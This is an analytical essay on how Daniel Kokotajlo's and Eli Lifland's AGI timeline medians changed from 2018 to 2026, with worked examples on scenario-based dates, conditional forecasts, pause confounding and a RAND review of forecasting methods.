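Kokotajlo and Lifland are unusually good test cases for this because they have published their past medians with reasons. The table shows their dates for AGI, by which they mean something like TED-AI, as given in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The early figures are based on rough conversions from other questions.

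| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

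Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting a move to 2035 in mid-2024. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly, and his reasons support it. In 2021 he discounted the views of AI researchers and safety specialists because he thought that people who expect AI soon are more likely to join those fields. By July 2022 he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, which was a good reason to move his forecast.

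Other reasons for changing a forecast were weaker. Lifland says he forgets exactly why he moved to 2038, and that he moved to 2035 at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. Being around them is not evidence about AI, though their arguments might have been. He deserves credit for admitting this, since a forecaster can easily supply a better reason afterwards.

Kokotajlo's median forecast stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so the time remaining shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. A forecast based on a trend should keep the same date while the trend holds. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, citing an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. But he suspected that he found the argument convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already changed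 his intuitions.

Forecasters who put real weight on a sudden jump in AI progress should move their dates later when it fails to happen, even if progress is faster than before. This can explain why Kokotajlo later moved his date to the end of 2029, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose views he recommended. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might already reach eight hours by August, and GPT-5's was little more than two.

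Lifland's moves to 2033 and 2035 came partly from corrections to the group's model and partly from the finding that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. Correcting a mistake is a sound reason to change a date, but it also shows that the earlier range should have been wider, because the earlier model already contained the mistake.

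During 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, and their lowest estimate for TED-AI before 2028 was 35%. Lifland's median in January had been 2035, so he had shifted a lot of probability to earlier years in ten months.

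Moving the forecast earlier was right, because METR's result was much more likely under faster versions of the model. The size of the November move is harder to justify, because it relied mainly on METR's heavily redacted report. Part of the change since January may come from the group's decision in August to assume no deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive.

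On a consistent measure, Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years during 2025, which is small compared with a range that extended to 2195. But a reader of the group's December 2025 post thought the dates had jumped from 2027 to 2031 and said they had lost some trust in the group's forecasting.

### How a mode became a median

Much of the apparent jump came from comparing different things. In early 2026 several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the year in *AI 2027*, which its authors considered the most likely, with a date from the new model. According to the AI Futures Project, that date was not Kokotajlo's, because the model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default.

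Voss (2026) repeated the error on 12 October in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. His median was 2028 the previous April and December 2030 in January. By October he had also moved his dates earlier twice, so the headline was wrong about the direction as well as the numbers.

Dates from scenarios also call for caution because a story that always takes the most likely next step can end too early. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by deciding what would come next, and then rewritten from the start in the same way. Suppose AI needs five more advances, each of which takes one year with a probability of 60% and four years with a probability of 40%. The most likely time for each is one year, so the story ends after five years. But the chance that all five go that quickly is only 8%, and the most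 likely total is 11 years.

### Forecasts with conditions

A forecast that assumes no interference can be useful, and the AI Futures Project thinks it is more informative than guessing how much governments will slow AI development. To turn it into an overall probability, forecasters have to weigh each way that development might be interrupted, as in this invented example for AI that surpasses the smartest humans by 2036.

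| What happens to AI development | Probability | Chance of arrival by 2036 if it does |
|---|---|---|
| No major interruption | 60% | 75% |
| Investors withdraw and funding collapses | 25% | 45% |
| Laws or an international pause slow it down | 15% | 30% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 61%, compared with 75% if nothing interrupts development.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about what a policy would do. Suppose AI is equally likely to be advancing fast or slowly. Fast progress frightens governments, so they agree on a pause in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. A pause lowers the chance that AI arrives by 2036 from 90% to 60% in the fast cases and from 30% to 10% in the slow ones. Yet arrival is more likely overall in worlds with a pause (53%) than in worlds without one (48%), because most pauses happen when progress is fast. A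 minister who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that pausing speeds AI up. It would be better to ask how much a pause changes the chance of arrival at a given speed of progress.

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Lifland and colleagues used their November dates to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, that won't show whether their forecast was right.

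### Gaps in the methods

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the methods review published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasters ask more conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. It argues that telling officials an event has a 20% chance gives them little idea whether anything they do would change those odds.

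Besides the shortage of resolved forecasts, the review names three gaps. Benchmarks stop being useful, often within two years of release, as models reach the top scores or train on the answers. Outsiders have no continuous view of what the newest models can do. And independent researchers don't routinely test the most influential forecasting models by challenging their assumptions and comparing their predictions with events, as happens in climate science. METR's study at Anthropic partly fills the second gap, but the redactions show how much depends on the company's consent. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model led to improvements, but one unpaid blogger's work is no substitute for routine testing.

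The review needs some checking too. Language models wrote most of its first draft, while people directed and fact-checked the work. The review's summary says that full automation of labour (FAOL) requires economic deployment, but the survey's definition requires only that it be feasible. This error would give readers a false explanation of why the FAOL date is 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

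Its most practical advice is to decide in advance what would change a plan. Two of its suggested triggers are AI that completes software projects that take several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Writing these triggers down early makes it harder to explain the evidence away later.

Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger of this kind. It applies when AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. METR's lower figure of 1.4 would fall short of the threshold. The policy doesn't settle the disagreement because its wording leaves open which measurements count.
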